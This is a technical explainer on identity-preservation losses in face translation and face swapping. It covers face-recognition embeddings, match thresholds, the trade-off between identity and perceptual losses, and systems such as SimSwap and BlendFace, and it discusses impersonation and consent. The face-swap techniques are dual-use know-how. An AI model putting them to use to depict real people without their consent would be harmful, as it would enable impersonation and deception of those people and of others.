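# Identity-preservation losses in face translation, impersonation and consent

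## How a computer judges that two pictures show the same person

Face translation produces a new picture or video from a picture of a face, keeping some properties of the original and changing others. Examples include ageing filters, face swaps, talking-head videos and image generators that place a person in a new scene. The output often has to preserve the person's identity, so engineers train the system with an identity-preservation loss (identity loss for short). This is a penalty that grows as the output stops matching a chosen person, as measured by a face-recognition network. The penalty works the same way whether the chosen person asked for the picture or doesn't know about it.

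One ordinary case of face translation is turning a painted portrait back into a photograph. In *Identity-preserving Face Recovery from Stylized Portraits*, Shiri, Yu and colleagues (2019) made training portraits by using a program to repaint celebrity photographs in styles such as that of Munch's *The Scream*, so they had the true photograph of each face for comparison. For each style, they gave a separate face-recognition program 1,000 recovered faces and 1,000 true photographs, and counted how often the right person was among the five closest matches. Random guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time. On the styles used in training, the rate was 25% for CycleGAN, a general-purpose picture translator, 85% for an earlier system of their own without an identity loss, and 91% for their new system, which has one. These scores don't isolate the effect of the identity loss, because the systems differ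 in other ways too (CycleGAN, for example, trains without matched pairs). But when Shiri and colleagues removed only the identity loss from the new system, some faces came out with the wrong hair colour or apparently the wrong sex.

### Why a translator may change the person

Nothing in CycleGAN's training forbids such changes. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, trained it with two kinds of penalty. One is for realism. A network called the discriminator practises telling generated pictures from real ones, and the generator, the network that makes the pictures, incurs a penalty when the discriminator classifies its output as fake. A flawless photograph of the wrong person costs nothing under that rule. Zhu and colleagues were explicit about the gap: a large enough network can map its inputs onto any random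 permutation of the target pictures and still match their overall distribution. Their remedy was to train a translator in the opposite direction as well, and to penalise whatever the round trip fails to restore:

‖F(G(p)) − p‖₁ + ‖G(F(q)) − q‖₁

In the portrait case, p is a portrait, q is a photograph, G translates portraits into photographs, and F translates photographs back into portraits. The norm ‖·‖₁ adds up the pixel-by-pixel differences. This cycle-consistency penalty discourages G from turning every portrait into the same photograph, but it still allows G to swap people's identities consistently. If G turns Anna's portrait into a photograph of Berta, and F turns that photograph back into the same portrait of Anna, the penalty is zero.

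A network can also meet the reconstruction requirement by hiding details of the original in the translated image. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. Black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstructed photograph, although the map showed the roof as solid grey. The map stored the missing detail in a faint high-frequency pattern that a viewer would not notice. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 spoiled the reconstruction, as did saving the map as a JPEG. The experiment used maps, but the same could happen with faces. A faint pattern could allow the network to restore Anna's features in her reconstructed portrait even though the translated photograph visibly shows someone else.

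### Embeddings

These penalties don't measure whether two pictures show the same person. A face-recognition network, or recogniser, does this by converting each face picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that pictures of the same person have embeddings that are close together. Comparing pixels wouldn't work, because a turn of the head changes nearly all of them.

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used 128 numbers, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Every face is then a point on a sphere of radius 1. They trained the network on triplets: an anchor picture a, another picture p of the same person, and a picture n of somebody else. For each triplet the embedding f should satisfy

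‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + 0.2 < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

In each triplet, the squared distance from a picture to the stranger's picture should exceed its squared distance to the other picture of the same person by at least 0.2. The loss is the amount by which a triplet falls short of this margin, or zero if it meets it. Most random triplets already meet the margin and contribute nothing to the training, so the choice of triplets is important. Picking the most confusable strangers early on could make the network give every face the same embedding, so Schroff and colleagues favoured strangers' pictures that were farther away than the matching picture but still inside the margin. They trained the network on between 100 and 200 million face pictures of about 8 million people, without specifying which facial features it should use.

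ArcFace reaches a similar result by classification. In *ArcFace* (2018), Deng, Guo and colleagues gave each person in the training set a centre, a direction in a space of 512 numbers, which training adjusts along with the network. For every picture the network's embedding makes some angle θ with its own person's centre and angles θⱼ with everyone else's. Ordinary classification would push θ below the others. Deng and colleagues first add a handicap of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees:

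loss = −log [ e^(64 cos(θ + 0.5)) / ( e^(64 cos(θ + 0.5)) + Σⱼ e^(64 cos θⱼ) ) ]

A picture that is only slightly nearer to its own person's centre than to a stranger's still incurs a large loss, so training pulls each person's pictures together and widens the gaps between people. On the Labeled Faces in the Wild photograph benchmark, a version trained on a fairly small dataset placed pictures 28 degrees from their own person's centre on average, while the nearest other person's centre lay 67 degrees away. After training, Deng and colleagues discard the layer of centres and keep only the part that computes embeddings. The main version was trained on pictures of 85,000 people, but it also works on people outside that set, so a face translator can set a target from one photograph of anybody.

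### The identity loss

Because embeddings have length 1, closeness comes down to a single number. Multiply two embeddings entry by entry, add the products, and the result is the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is the identity score of the two pictures. Write R for the recogniser, x for a photograph of the depicted person (the real person whose identity the output carries) and y for the output. The identity loss is then

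L = 1 − cos(R(x), R(y))

Suppose embeddings had three numbers, with R(x) = (1, 0, 0) and R(y) = (0.8, 0.6, 0). Both have length 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The similarity is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.8, so the loss is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. FaceNet's measure, the squared distance, is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is twice the loss, so both measures rank pairs of faces in the same order.

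The next step is to work out which small change in R(y) would lower the loss. Here, the first number should rise and the second should fall, turning R(y) towards (1, 0, 0). A recogniser is a chain of differentiable operations, so calculus can carry this correction, the gradient, backwards from the embedding to the pixels of y and then to the generator's weights. Those weights shift slightly, and the process repeats many thousands of times. The recogniser's own weights stay fixed, or "frozen". If they could change too, training could reach zero loss by making the recogniser give every face the same embedding, so that any output would count as a perfect match.

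Tarollo, Fontanini and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Identity Injection for Semantic Face Image Synthesis*, used this form of the loss in a system that redraws a face from a map of its regions (hair, eyes, mouth and so on). They also fed the recogniser's embedding to the generator as an input, so the results cannot be attributed to the loss alone. With FaceNet as the recogniser in training, the average identity score between original and redrawn faces rose from 0.74 to 0.90 as measured by a separately trained copy of FaceNet. The score rose only from 0.75 to 0.80 when measured by MobileFace, and from 0.52 to 0.64 when measured by IR152, both of which differ in design from FaceNet. Different recognisers score on different scales, so the differences between these gains are weak evidence on their own. Still, the largest gain was on the design used in training, as one would expect if part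 of the improvement were specific to FaceNet.

### Match thresholds

An identity score is a matter of degree, but a banking app needs a yes or no answer. A verification system therefore uses a match threshold, the score above which it declares that two pictures show the same person. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* defines the false match rate as the likelihood that a system matches pictures of different people, and the false non-match rate as the probability that it fails to match two pictures of the same person. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate.

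There is no natural threshold for deciding that two pictures show the same person. Schroff and colleagues found that a squared distance of 1.1 classified every pair correctly in one illustration with varied poses and lighting, but the best threshold on Labeled Faces in the Wild was 1.242. These distances correspond to identity scores of 0.45 and 0.38, so the toy pair above, which scored 0.8, would count as the same person under either threshold. Deng and colleagues found that differences in age and pose make pictures of the same person less similar, which moves the best threshold and leaves more pairs in the range where same-person and different-person scores overlap. A score of 0.5 therefore means little unless the reader knows which recogniser produced it and what kind of photographs were compared.

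Designers choose a false match rate they can tolerate and set the threshold to achieve it. The US standards agency NIST tightened the rate it requires from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. At 1 in 10,000, the best ArcFace model of 2018 accepted 95.6% of genuine pairs on IJB-C, a benchmark of stills and video frames. But false match rates are measured on real photographs of different people, who resemble each other only by chance, so they don't show how often a system would accept a picture from a generator trained partly to raise the identity score.

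### Perceptual loss

Tarollo and colleagues' system also trains on a perceptual loss, which is easy to confuse with an identity loss because the machinery is so similar. Johnson, Alahi and Li (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, took a frozen network called VGG-16, trained to classify the objects in photographs, and compared two pictures by their activations inside it. If φⱼ(y) stands for the activations of layer j, an array of C × H × W numbers, the loss between an output y and a target t is

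(1 / CHW) ‖φⱼ(y) − φⱼ(t)‖²

Matching an early layer of the network produces a picture nearly indistinguishable from the target, including its texture. If a deep layer is matched instead, the content and overall layout stay the same, but colour, texture and exact shape can change.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues tested such comparisons against human judgement in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). They showed people a small patch of a picture with two distorted versions, asked which version was closer, and collected 484,000 answers. Their measure, LPIPS, normalises the activations at each position, weights each channel, squares the differences, averages over positions and sums over layers. In one variant, the weights are learned from the human answers. Even without learned weights, standard networks agreed with people 67 to 69% of the time. Older formulas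 did so 63 to 64% of the time, and people themselves were only 73.9% consistent. Zhang and colleagues used patches of 64 by 64 pixels partly to keep the judgements on low-level similarity rather than on what the picture showed, and they did not ask anyone to judge identity.

Two photographs of the same woman, one facing left in sunlight and the other facing right under a lamp, have a large perceptual loss between them, although a good recogniser gives them a high identity score. A photograph of the woman and one of her cousin in the same chair, with the same light and smile, may have a small perceptual loss but a low identity score. A perceptual loss preserves the texture, layout and expression of a particular picture, so training a translator may benefit from both losses, which then have to be weighed against each other. The two losses differ in how the frozen network was trained and hardly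 at all in their formulas. Shiri and colleagues' identity loss is Johnson's formula with an inner layer of FaceNet in place of VGG. When they replaced FaceNet with VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, their sample faces were less faithful to the originals.

### Matching, resembling, deceiving

A low identity loss shows that one recogniser gives two pictures nearby embeddings, but not that people would find the faces alike. In *Generate Identity-Preserving Faces by Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), Li and Luo searched the output of a face generator for faces that FaceNet placed close to a target person. In two trials the results lay at distances of 0.64 and 0.60 from the target's photographs, which Li and Luo compared favourably with the 0.74 between two real photographs of one person. That comparison is generous, because 0.74 was the widest of three such distances in their example (the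 closest was 0.28) and FaceNet served as both the search tool and the test. Li and Luo expected the faces to pass with most people but not with anyone who knew the person, and they reported no trial with viewers. Tarollo and colleagues designed their system so that it could also produce a face that looks like one person to a human observer but matches another in a recogniser.

People's accuracy also varies with the photographs. In the figures Deng and colleagues cite, individual human judges were right about 97.3% of ordinary pairs but only 82.3% of pairs taken years apart. ArcFace's accuracy on the second group was 95.5%. Someone who knows the person may reject a likeness that a stranger would accept.

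Impersonation means getting a human or a machine to mistake a fake for the real person, and its success depends on the setting as well as the picture. A clear label can prevent the deception without changing the identity score or the likeness. In a hurried video call, even a blurred frame with a poor score may succeed.

A similarity score can't show whether the depicted person consented. A person consents to a depiction by agreeing beforehand to someone making it, with a fair idea of what it will show, who will make it and who will see it. Agreeing to have a holiday photograph online is not agreeing to new pictures computed from it. A replica (a realistic synthetic depiction of an identifiable real person) may convince a whole cinema audience and have the actor's consent, or convince nobody and still depict a stranger who never consented.

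## A 2017 system that turned face photographs into video

By 2017 several research groups were using frozen recognisers to keep a person's identity intact in generated pictures. In December of that year, Huang, Kratzwald and colleagues at ETH Zurich published *Face Translation between Images and Videos using Identity-aware CycleGAN*, which describes a system meant to turn a photograph of a face into a short video clip, and a clip into a photograph. They expected this to help with predicting how a face in a photograph would move and with getting clean stills out of poor footage.

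Every photograph and video frame measured 64 by 64 pixels, which is small by later standards. The smallest input that Schroff and colleagues used for FaceNet was 96 by 96 pixels.

Huang and colleagues used two collections of faces. The first combined 156,254 frontal photographs of celebrities from the CelebA dataset with 3,425 YouTube clips of 1,595 celebrities. The second, PaSC, has 9,376 stills and 2,802 clips of 293 people, taken with point-and-shoot cameras at varying distances and locations, which makes it closer to surveillance footage. Because matched pairs of photographs and clips are hard to collect, Huang and colleagues started from CycleGAN, which can be trained without them.

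### From photograph to video and back

The system has two generators. The first, V, compresses a photograph into a short code, then expands the code into a clip using filters that span neighbouring frames as well as neighbouring pixels. The second, P, compresses a clip into a code and expands it into a single picture.

Each generator trains against a critic, which scores each picture or clip on an open-ended scale rather than classifying it as real or fake, as CycleGAN's discriminators do. Training pushes the critic's average score for real samples above its average for generated ones, while the generator is trained to narrow that gap. A critic could widen the gap just by scaling up all its scores, so an added penalty with a weight of 10 keeps the slope of its output close to 1. Huang and colleagues found that training was more stable with critics than with the older losses.

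The system also keeps CycleGAN's round-trip penalty in both directions. This is odd for a clip that is turned into a photograph and back, because a still doesn't visibly show how the head moved. To restore the clip, V has to generate a likely movement, or P has to encode the real one invisibly in the still, as CycleGAN did with roof details in its maps. Either way, consistently swapping Anna for Berta would still add nothing to the penalty.

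### Pixels or embeddings

Huang and colleagues therefore added an identity term, and they tried two versions of it. Write x for a photograph, v for a real clip and vᵢ for frame i of that clip. The pixel term is

‖V(x)ᵢ − x‖₂ + ‖P(v) − vᵢ‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ squares the differences, adds them up and takes the root. It compares a frame of the generated clip with the input photograph, and a generated photograph with a frame of the input clip. The idea comes from CycleGAN, where a similar term helps to preserve colours.

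This pixel comparison is a poor measure of identity for moving faces. Many pixels change when the head turns or the mouth opens, so the term penalises the movement a video is supposed to contain. It also penalises a slightly different nose very little if the skin tone is right.

The embedding term makes the same comparisons after a frozen FaceNet, R, has converted each picture into an embedding:

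‖R(V(x)ᵢ) − R(x)‖₂ + ‖R(P(v)) − R(vᵢ)‖₂

Huang and colleagues averaged this distance over the frames of a clip. The head can now turn at little cost, provided that FaceNet gives the turned face nearly the same embedding. The full training loss is

critic losses + 1000 × cycle loss + 100 × identity loss

The weights multiply quantities of different sizes, so weighting the round trip ten times as heavily as identity doesn't make it ten times as important. At an embedding distance of 0.05, the identity loss adds 5 to the total. Huang and colleagues chose the weights by experiment and left balancing them automatically to future work.

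### The test on 1,000 samples

They then compared three versions of the system: one without an identity term, one with the pixel term and one with the embedding term. They measured the FaceNet distance between input and output for 1,000 generated samples, where a lower distance means a closer match. The percentages in the table are reductions relative to the version without an identity term.

| Task | No identity term | Pixel term | Embedding term |
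|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to video, celebrities | 0.0611 | 0.0493 (−19%) | 0.0428 (−30%) |
| Photograph to video, PaSC | 0.0523 | 0.0486 (−7%) | 0.0356 (−32%) |
| Video to photograph, celebrities | 0.0675 | 0.0621 (−8%) | 0.0538 (−20%) |
| Video to photograph, PaSC | 0.0678 | 0.0610 (−10%) | 0.0504 (−26%) |

The version trained with the embedding term scored best in all four comparisons, but FaceNet was used both to train it and to score it. That version would have reached a lower FaceNet distance even if it had only learned to match FaceNet's measure, a problem whenever the same recogniser is used for training and scoring. The smaller gains from the pixel term are more reliable evidence, since that training did not use FaceNet. Huang and colleagues gave no margins of error.

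They also ran no study with human viewers and instead judged the results by looking at sample pictures themselves. In one celebrity clip, a melodica, a small keyboard played by blowing, covers the person's mouth. They reported that the version with the pixel term failed to preserve that person's identity and that the version with the embedding term did better. All three versions had the most trouble with fast-moving faces and faces turned away from the camera.

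The distances are puzzlingly small. FaceNet's usual scale runs from 0 (identical) to 4 (the opposite extreme), and the closest pair of real photographs in Li and Luo's example was 0.28 apart. On that scale, even the version without an identity term produced near-perfect matches, yet Huang and colleagues saw it change the person in some samples. Their numbers may be on a different scale, and they reported neither a match threshold nor the distance between two real photographs of one person. The figures can therefore rank the three versions, but they can't show that the embedding term turned any failed match into a successful one.

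### Earlier tests in 2017

*Face Aging With Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Antipov, Baccouche and Dugelay, 2017) had appeared ten months earlier and contains a better test of pixels against embeddings. Its generator makes a face from an age group and a latent vector, a list of numbers that fixes everything else about the picture. To age a real person, the program first has to find a latent vector that reproduces the person's photograph, and then it changes the age group and keeps the vector. A separate network makes a first guess at the vector, and an optimiser improves it by reducing either the pixel distance or the FaceNet distance to the photograph. The generator's weights don't change during this search, so the face recogniser, FaceNet, is used to choose a single picture and not to train the system.

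Antipov and colleagues scored 10,000 reconstructions with OpenFace, a different recogniser from the one that guided the search. OpenFace accepted 53.2% of the first guesses as the same person, 59.8% after the pixel search and 82.9% after the FaceNet search. An advantage that large is hard to attribute to quirks of FaceNet alone. However, these figures are for reconstructions at the person's original age, and Antipov and colleagues gave no equivalent figures for the aged faces. They also noticed that the pixel search was better at reproducing hair colour and beards, while the FaceNet search was better at reproducing the shape of the head and eyes, all of which a friend might well use to recognise someone.

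Li and Luo's search, from June 2017, was cruder. Their generator made a face from 200 numbers. The program tried 1,000 random sets of these numbers, kept the set whose face FaceNet placed nearest to the target, and sampled again around it. It needed only FaceNet's output and no gradient. The search was meant to stop at a distance of 0.4, but neither of the two faces they reported came that close to the target. They suggested that police with only one photograph of a suspect could use such pictures.

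Other groups used the recogniser during training, as the Zurich system did later. The benefit depended on what other information the generator received. *Synthesizing Normalized Faces from Facial Identity Features* (Cole, Belanger and colleagues, 2017) describes a Google system that turns any photograph of a face into an evenly lit frontal portrait with a neutral expression. Its generator takes FaceNet's inner features as input, so it already has most of the identity information FaceNet extracts. Every test portrait fell within FaceNet's threshold of 1.242 from its original when the system was trained with an identity loss, and about 98% did without it. Cole and colleagues described the visible difference as subtle, mostly around the eyes and eyebrows.

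The loss had a much larger effect where the input showed little of the face. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Face Rotation*, a separate team from the one in Zurich, trained a network to produce a frontal view from a side view. Their identity loss compared the last two layers of a recogniser called Light CNN. They then had Light CNN match each generated view against a gallery of photographs, with these results:

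| Angle of the input face | Correct closest match without identity loss | With identity loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90° (full profile) | 43.23% | 64.64% |
| 60° | 70.99% | 87.72% |
| 15° | 97.06% | 98.68% |

At 15 degrees almost the whole face is visible, so the network has little to fill in. In full profile it has to generate the hidden half of the face, and the identity loss narrows down how that half can look. This system, too, was both trained and scored with Light CNN, so the 21-point gain at 90 degrees probably overstates the improvement in likeness. Removing the part of the generator that handles the eyes, nose and mouth separately lowered the score almost as much, to 44.13%.

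The chosen identity need not belong to the person in the input picture. In *Attribute-Guided Face Generation Using Conditional CycleGAN*, Lu, Tai and Tang (2017) sharpened very low-resolution faces with a CycleGAN that also receives a Light CNN embedding. In one example, the blurred input shows a woman and the embedding comes from a photograph of a man. The output has her overall face shape and his identity. Lu and colleagues got good results only after adding a loss that compares the output's embedding with the chosen one. Cole and colleagues reached 98% without such a loss, but their generator only had to draw frontal, neutral portraits.

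### Whether the frozen network has to know faces

All these systems used a network trained on faces. When Shiri and colleagues recovered photographs from portraits, the faces were less faithful with the object classifier VGG-19 than with FaceNet. They compared the two only in a few sample pictures and gave no retrieval rate or other score for the VGG-19 version, so the size of the difference is unknown.

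Their results do show that the FaceNet loss as a whole was useful. Adding it to a system with a pixel loss and a discriminator raised the structural similarity to the true photograph from 0.62 to 0.72 on styles used in training, and from 0.58 to 0.68 on new styles. This measure has a maximum of 1, for identical pictures, and doesn't involve a recogniser, so fitting to FaceNet can't explain the gain. But matching the light and texture raises the score too, not just matching the person. Shiri and colleagues also asked 25 graduate students to rate recovered faces for visual quality and fidelity to the person. The students preferred the full system to six others, but they did not see a version without the identity loss.

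Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a similar choice in *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*. They fine-tuned Wan 2.2, a large open model that animates a starting picture, with a reward for keeping the face the same. The average face similarity between the video frames and the starting picture was 0.578 before tuning. It rose to 0.610 when the reward came from CLIP, a general-purpose image network, and to 0.694 when it came from ArcFace. A face-similarity score favours a reward from a face recogniser, but the result agrees with what Shiri and colleagues saw in their pictures.

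### When the identity term is too strong

The Zurich version with the embedding term did not always produce the best-looking output. Huang, Kratzwald and colleagues suspected that the term was strong enough to keep the system from producing more plausible pictures. The team working on side views had encountered the same problem. When they used the identity loss without a discriminator, the faces tended to have artefacts, because a picture can move closer to the target embedding while looking less like a natural face. They therefore trained with both. Shiri and colleagues instead lowered the weight of the identity loss slightly after each pass through the training data, until it reached half its starting value.

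In video, too strong an identity term can also stop the face from moving. Shen and colleagues found that their model could most easily get a high ArcFace reward by copying the face from the starting picture into every frame, with the same expression, even when the instructions said the eyes should open. To prevent this, they compared each generated frame with all the frames of a real video of the person, so that a range of expressions could get a high reward. They also penalised the model for drifting far from its original behaviour.

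Without the penalty on drift, face similarity reached 0.754, the highest in the study, but an AI model classed 58% of the videos as unnaturally rigid. With both safeguards, similarity was 0.694 and 10% of the videos were classed as rigid, compared with 7% before any tuning. Shen and colleagues also showed 96 volunteers videos made from 50 starting pictures. The volunteers preferred the tuned models to the originals for keeping the person's identity and rated them about equal on the amount of movement.

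## Face swapping: one person's identity on another person's picture

An identity loss can also make a face match somebody other than the person in the picture, and most modern face swaps rely on this. A face swap takes the identity from a photograph of the depicted person, and the pose, expression, lighting and background from a base image, which shows somebody else. (Research papers usually call the first photograph the source and the second the target.) The formula for the identity loss stays the same, but the generator now alters a picture of someone else. Lu and colleagues had already done this with blurred faces in 2017.

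Face swapping with neural networks became popular in the same year with a program called Deepfakes. *Region-Aware Face Swapping* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains that the program's network learned to swap the faces of only two particular people. *SimSwap* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) described a system that can put any face on any other, using only one photograph of the depicted person.

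### How SimSwap inserts an identity

The encoder in SimSwap's generator converts the base image into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that each record where some visual pattern occurs. A frozen ArcFace converts the depicted person's photograph into an embedding. A series of layers then adjusts the feature maps according to the embedding, and a decoder turns the adjusted maps back into a picture. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026), a survey, describes this combination of encoder, identity injection and decoder as typical of a family of swapping systems.

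The adjustment is a technique from style transfer called adaptive instance normalisation. For each feature map h it computes

s × (h − mean(h)) / std(h) + b

where std is the standard deviation, and small trained layers calculate s and b from the embedding. Suppose a map has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and its value at one point is 8. Normalising gives (8 − 4) / 2 = 2. If the embedding leads to s = 3 and b = 1, the new value is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. As long as s is positive, points that stood out before still stand out, so the layout of the base image survives. The overall level and contrast of each pattern now depend on the depicted person.

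Training such a system is difficult because there is usually no photograph of the depicted person in exactly the base image's pose and light to compare the output with. Chen and colleagues therefore alternate between two kinds of training batch. In the first, both inputs are the same photograph, so the output should match it, and a reconstruction loss adds up the pixel differences. In the second, the inputs show different people, and the reconstruction loss doesn't apply. For these batches, the identity loss pulls the output towards the depicted person, discriminators penalise unrealistic pictures, and a further term keeps the output close to the base image.

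That further term, called weak feature matching, resembles a perceptual loss, but it takes its activations from the discriminator and not from a frozen network:

Σᵢ (1 / Nᵢ) ‖Dᵢ(y) − Dᵢ(t)‖₁, for layers i = m to M

Here y is the output, t is the base image, and Dᵢ stands for the Nᵢ activations in layer i. The sum leaves out the layers before m, which respond to fine texture. Matching those too would push the generator to reproduce the skin and features of the person in the base image.

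Chen and colleagues measured the effect of this choice by using a recogniser to look for the closest match to each swapped face and counting how often it found the depicted person. The rate was 73.64% when they matched all the layers, 92.83% when they matched only the later ones, and 96.57% when they left feature matching out. They adopted matching only the later layers, which gives up a few points of identity to keep more of the base image.

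### The conflict between the losses

Xu and colleagues' training loss is simpler, and the conflict is easier to see in it:

0.15 × [1 − cos(R(x), R(y))] + 0.8 × LPIPS(t, y) + reconstruction loss

Here x is the depicted person's photograph, R is ArcFace, and LPIPS is Zhang and colleagues' perceptual measure. The reconstruction loss has a weight of 1 and applies only when the two inputs are the same picture, as they are in one training pair in five. For the other pairs, the identity term falls as the face becomes more like the depicted person's, and the LPIPS term rises as the output becomes less like the base image.

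The weights determine whether the identity loss or LPIPS dominates. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. The last two columns add the identity loss to LPIPS, first with equal weights and then with LPIPS weighted five times as heavily.

| Output | Identity score | LPIPS | Total, equal weights | Total, LPIPS × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face left unchanged | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
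| Partial swap | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Full swap | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.30 |

With equal weights, the full swap has the lowest total. With an LPIPS weight of 4, the full swap and the unchanged face tie. With a weight of 5, the unchanged face has a lower total than the full swap (1.15 versus 1.30), but the partial swap has the lowest of the three. A generator trained with a weight of 5 may therefore produce a face somewhere between the two people, with an identity score that passes one match threshold and fails another.

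In Xu and colleagues' formula, the LPIPS term has slightly more than five times the weight of the identity term. With their weights, the invented numbers would give a total loss of 0.175 for leaving the face unchanged and 0.205 for a full swap, so the unchanged face would score better. Their system does swap faces, so its real numbers must be different. Under their weights, a swap that raises the identity score by 0.6 lowers the total loss only if it adds less than about 0.11 to the perceptual loss. The system helps limit that increase by predicting a soft mask around the face and restoring the base image outside it, so the background and most of the hair add almost nothing to the loss.

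Xu and colleagues also give their generator separate features for the depicted person's lips, nose, brows and eyes, extracted by an encoder, instead of an ArcFace embedding. They use ArcFace only in the training loss. They objected to SimSwap's method because it applies the same adjustment across the whole feature map, and because a recogniser's embedding also contains traces of the hairstyle, lighting and background.

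Xu and colleagues tested their system on FaceForensics++, a collection of 1,000 YouTube videos, using CosFace, a face recogniser that had no role in the training. CosFace identified the depicted person as the closest match for 96.7% of their swapped faces and 89.7% of SimSwap's. SimSwap had smaller errors in head pose (1.94 against 2.53) and expression (2.39 against 2.92), so part of the difference between the two systems comes from how each balances identity against keeping the base image's pose and expression. Fifty people also chose which of five systems' outputs best combined the depicted person's identity with the other qualities of the base image. They chose Xu and colleagues' system 49% of the time and SimSwap 13%. Because each vote covered both criteria, the results don't establish which system's faces looked most like the depicted person.

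A low pose or expression error doesn't prove that a swap is good either. Kim, Lee and Zhang (2021) pointed out in *Smooth-Swap* that a model that changed nothing would get the best scores on both.

### Turning the identity weight up

When Chen and colleagues doubled the weight of SimSwap's identity loss, the generator overfitted to the loss and began to bring the depicted person's hair into the picture. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of a larger change by training the same generator with identity weights of 1 and 4, using either ArcFace or their own recogniser. The identity distances in the table come from a third recogniser, trained on the VGGFace2 photographs. Identity distance and face-shape error compare the output with the depicted person, and expression error compares it with the base image. Lower is better for all three.

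| Recogniser in the loss | Identity weight | Identity distance | Face-shape error | Expression error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' own | 1 | 107.1 | 0.610 | 0.669 |
| Kim and colleagues' own | 4 | 101.7 | 0.565 | 0.722 |
| ArcFace | 1 | 103.8 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| ArcFace | 4 | 98.1 | 0.684 | 0.914 |

With both recognisers, the higher weight brought the output closer to the depicted person but increased the expression error, by about a quarter with ArcFace and by 8% with the other recogniser. The higher weight also did not improve face shape when ArcFace was in the loss.

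Some engineers change the weight during training. *MotionSwap* (Patil, Modi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt SimSwap with an identity weight that falls linearly from 40 to zero over 400,000 steps. The generator first learns to change the person, then to improve realism and fidelity to the base image. A schedule with a gentler early decline gave an identity similarity of 0.82, against 0.79 with fixed weights. Chen and colleagues had trained SimSwap with a constant weight of 10.

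Jiang and Dong (2022) report an extreme case in *Facke*, a swapping network they trained with an identity loss but no discriminator. It pasted a complete, front-facing face onto every base image, whichever way the head was turned, because ArcFace gives the best match when the whole face is visible. The network had the lowest ArcFace loss of the five systems they compared, 0.005 against 0.008 for their version of SimSwap. But it did worse than SimSwap on the distance measured by a second recogniser, 0.020 against 0.012. Jiang and Dong had added that recogniser to stop systems trained on ArcFace from "cheating". Like the Zurich team's distances, these are too small to be on the usual scale, but the order of the two systems still reversed between recognisers.

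### Why ArcFace is a difficult guide

Kim and colleagues attributed their results to the way ArcFace is trained. Training pulls all pictures of a person close together in the embedding, whatever the person's age or weight. This makes recognition easier but discards information about faces that fall between two identities, such as a half-finished swap. If the embedding jumps abruptly from one person to another, the generator receives erratic gradients, and the penalty for changing the base image pulls the face back to where it began. Face shape suffers most, because replacing a round chin with a pointed one changes many pixels.

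Their own recogniser trains on pairs of pictures in a way that leaves more of this information in the embedding. To compare it with ArcFace, they moved in nine steps from one face's embedding to another's and looked up the nearest real photograph at each step. Over 64 pairs of faces, the path passed through 4.25 different photographs on average with ArcFace and 5.13 with their recogniser, a modest difference that means ArcFace's path stuck at the same photograph more often. The effect on training was larger. A generator guided by ArcFace made little change to the identity before 400,000 steps, while one guided by their recogniser began to change it by 100,000. The two recognisers did about equally well at ordinary recognition on Labeled Faces in the Wild.

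ArcFace is still effective, since the version with the shortest identity distance in the table above was trained with it. But that version had a less accurate face shape and the worst expression of the four, so something other than an accurate face shape produced the match.

*BlendFace* (Shiohara, Yang and Taketomi, 2023) identifies one likely way that hairstyle enters ArcFace's identity embedding. The researchers blended the inner face from a photograph of one person into a photograph of someone else whose features lay in similar positions, after matching the colours. The composites had the first person's eyes, nose and mouth and the second person's hair and head. ArcFace gave them lower identity scores with the first person than it gave to pairs of genuine photographs of that person. People often keep the same hairstyle from one photograph to the next, so ArcFace learns to use hair to tell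 them apart during training.

This is a problem for face swapping because even an ideal output, with the depicted person's face under the base image's hair, incurs an identity loss, and the generator can reduce that loss by changing the hair as well. Glasses seem to cause less trouble. Jiang and Dong observed that ArcFace learns to ignore them because the same person appears both with and without them.

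As a remedy, Shiohara and colleagues retrained ArcFace with composites in place of half of its training pictures, each labelled with the name of the person whose inner face it showed. They call the new recogniser BlendFace. A swapping system uses a recogniser both to supply the embedding that goes into the generator and to compute the identity loss, so they tried all four combinations of ArcFace and BlendFace in these two roles. The identity columns give distances from the depicted person, and the pose and gaze columns give errors relative to the base image.

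| Embedding from | Loss from | Distance by ArcFace | Distance by BlendFace | Pose error | Gaze error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | ArcFace | 0.331 | 0.292 | 0.0139 | 0.145 |
| BlendFace | ArcFace | 0.425 | 0.273 | 0.0128 | 0.138 |
| ArcFace | BlendFace | 0.412 | 0.270 | 0.0131 | 0.138 |
| BlendFace | BlendFace | 0.463 | 0.257 | 0.0125 | 0.130 |

Each recogniser gave the shortest distance to the system that used it for both purposes, so the identity scores can't be used to tell which system makes the better likeness. The pose and gaze scores are more informative because other programs measured them, and BlendFace did best on both. Shiohara and colleagues concluded that ArcFace underrates good swaps. Alternatively, the BlendFace system may transfer less of the person. They concede part of this, acknowledging that the system hardly changes the shape of the face, so an output may have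 the depicted person's features but not look like them in outline.

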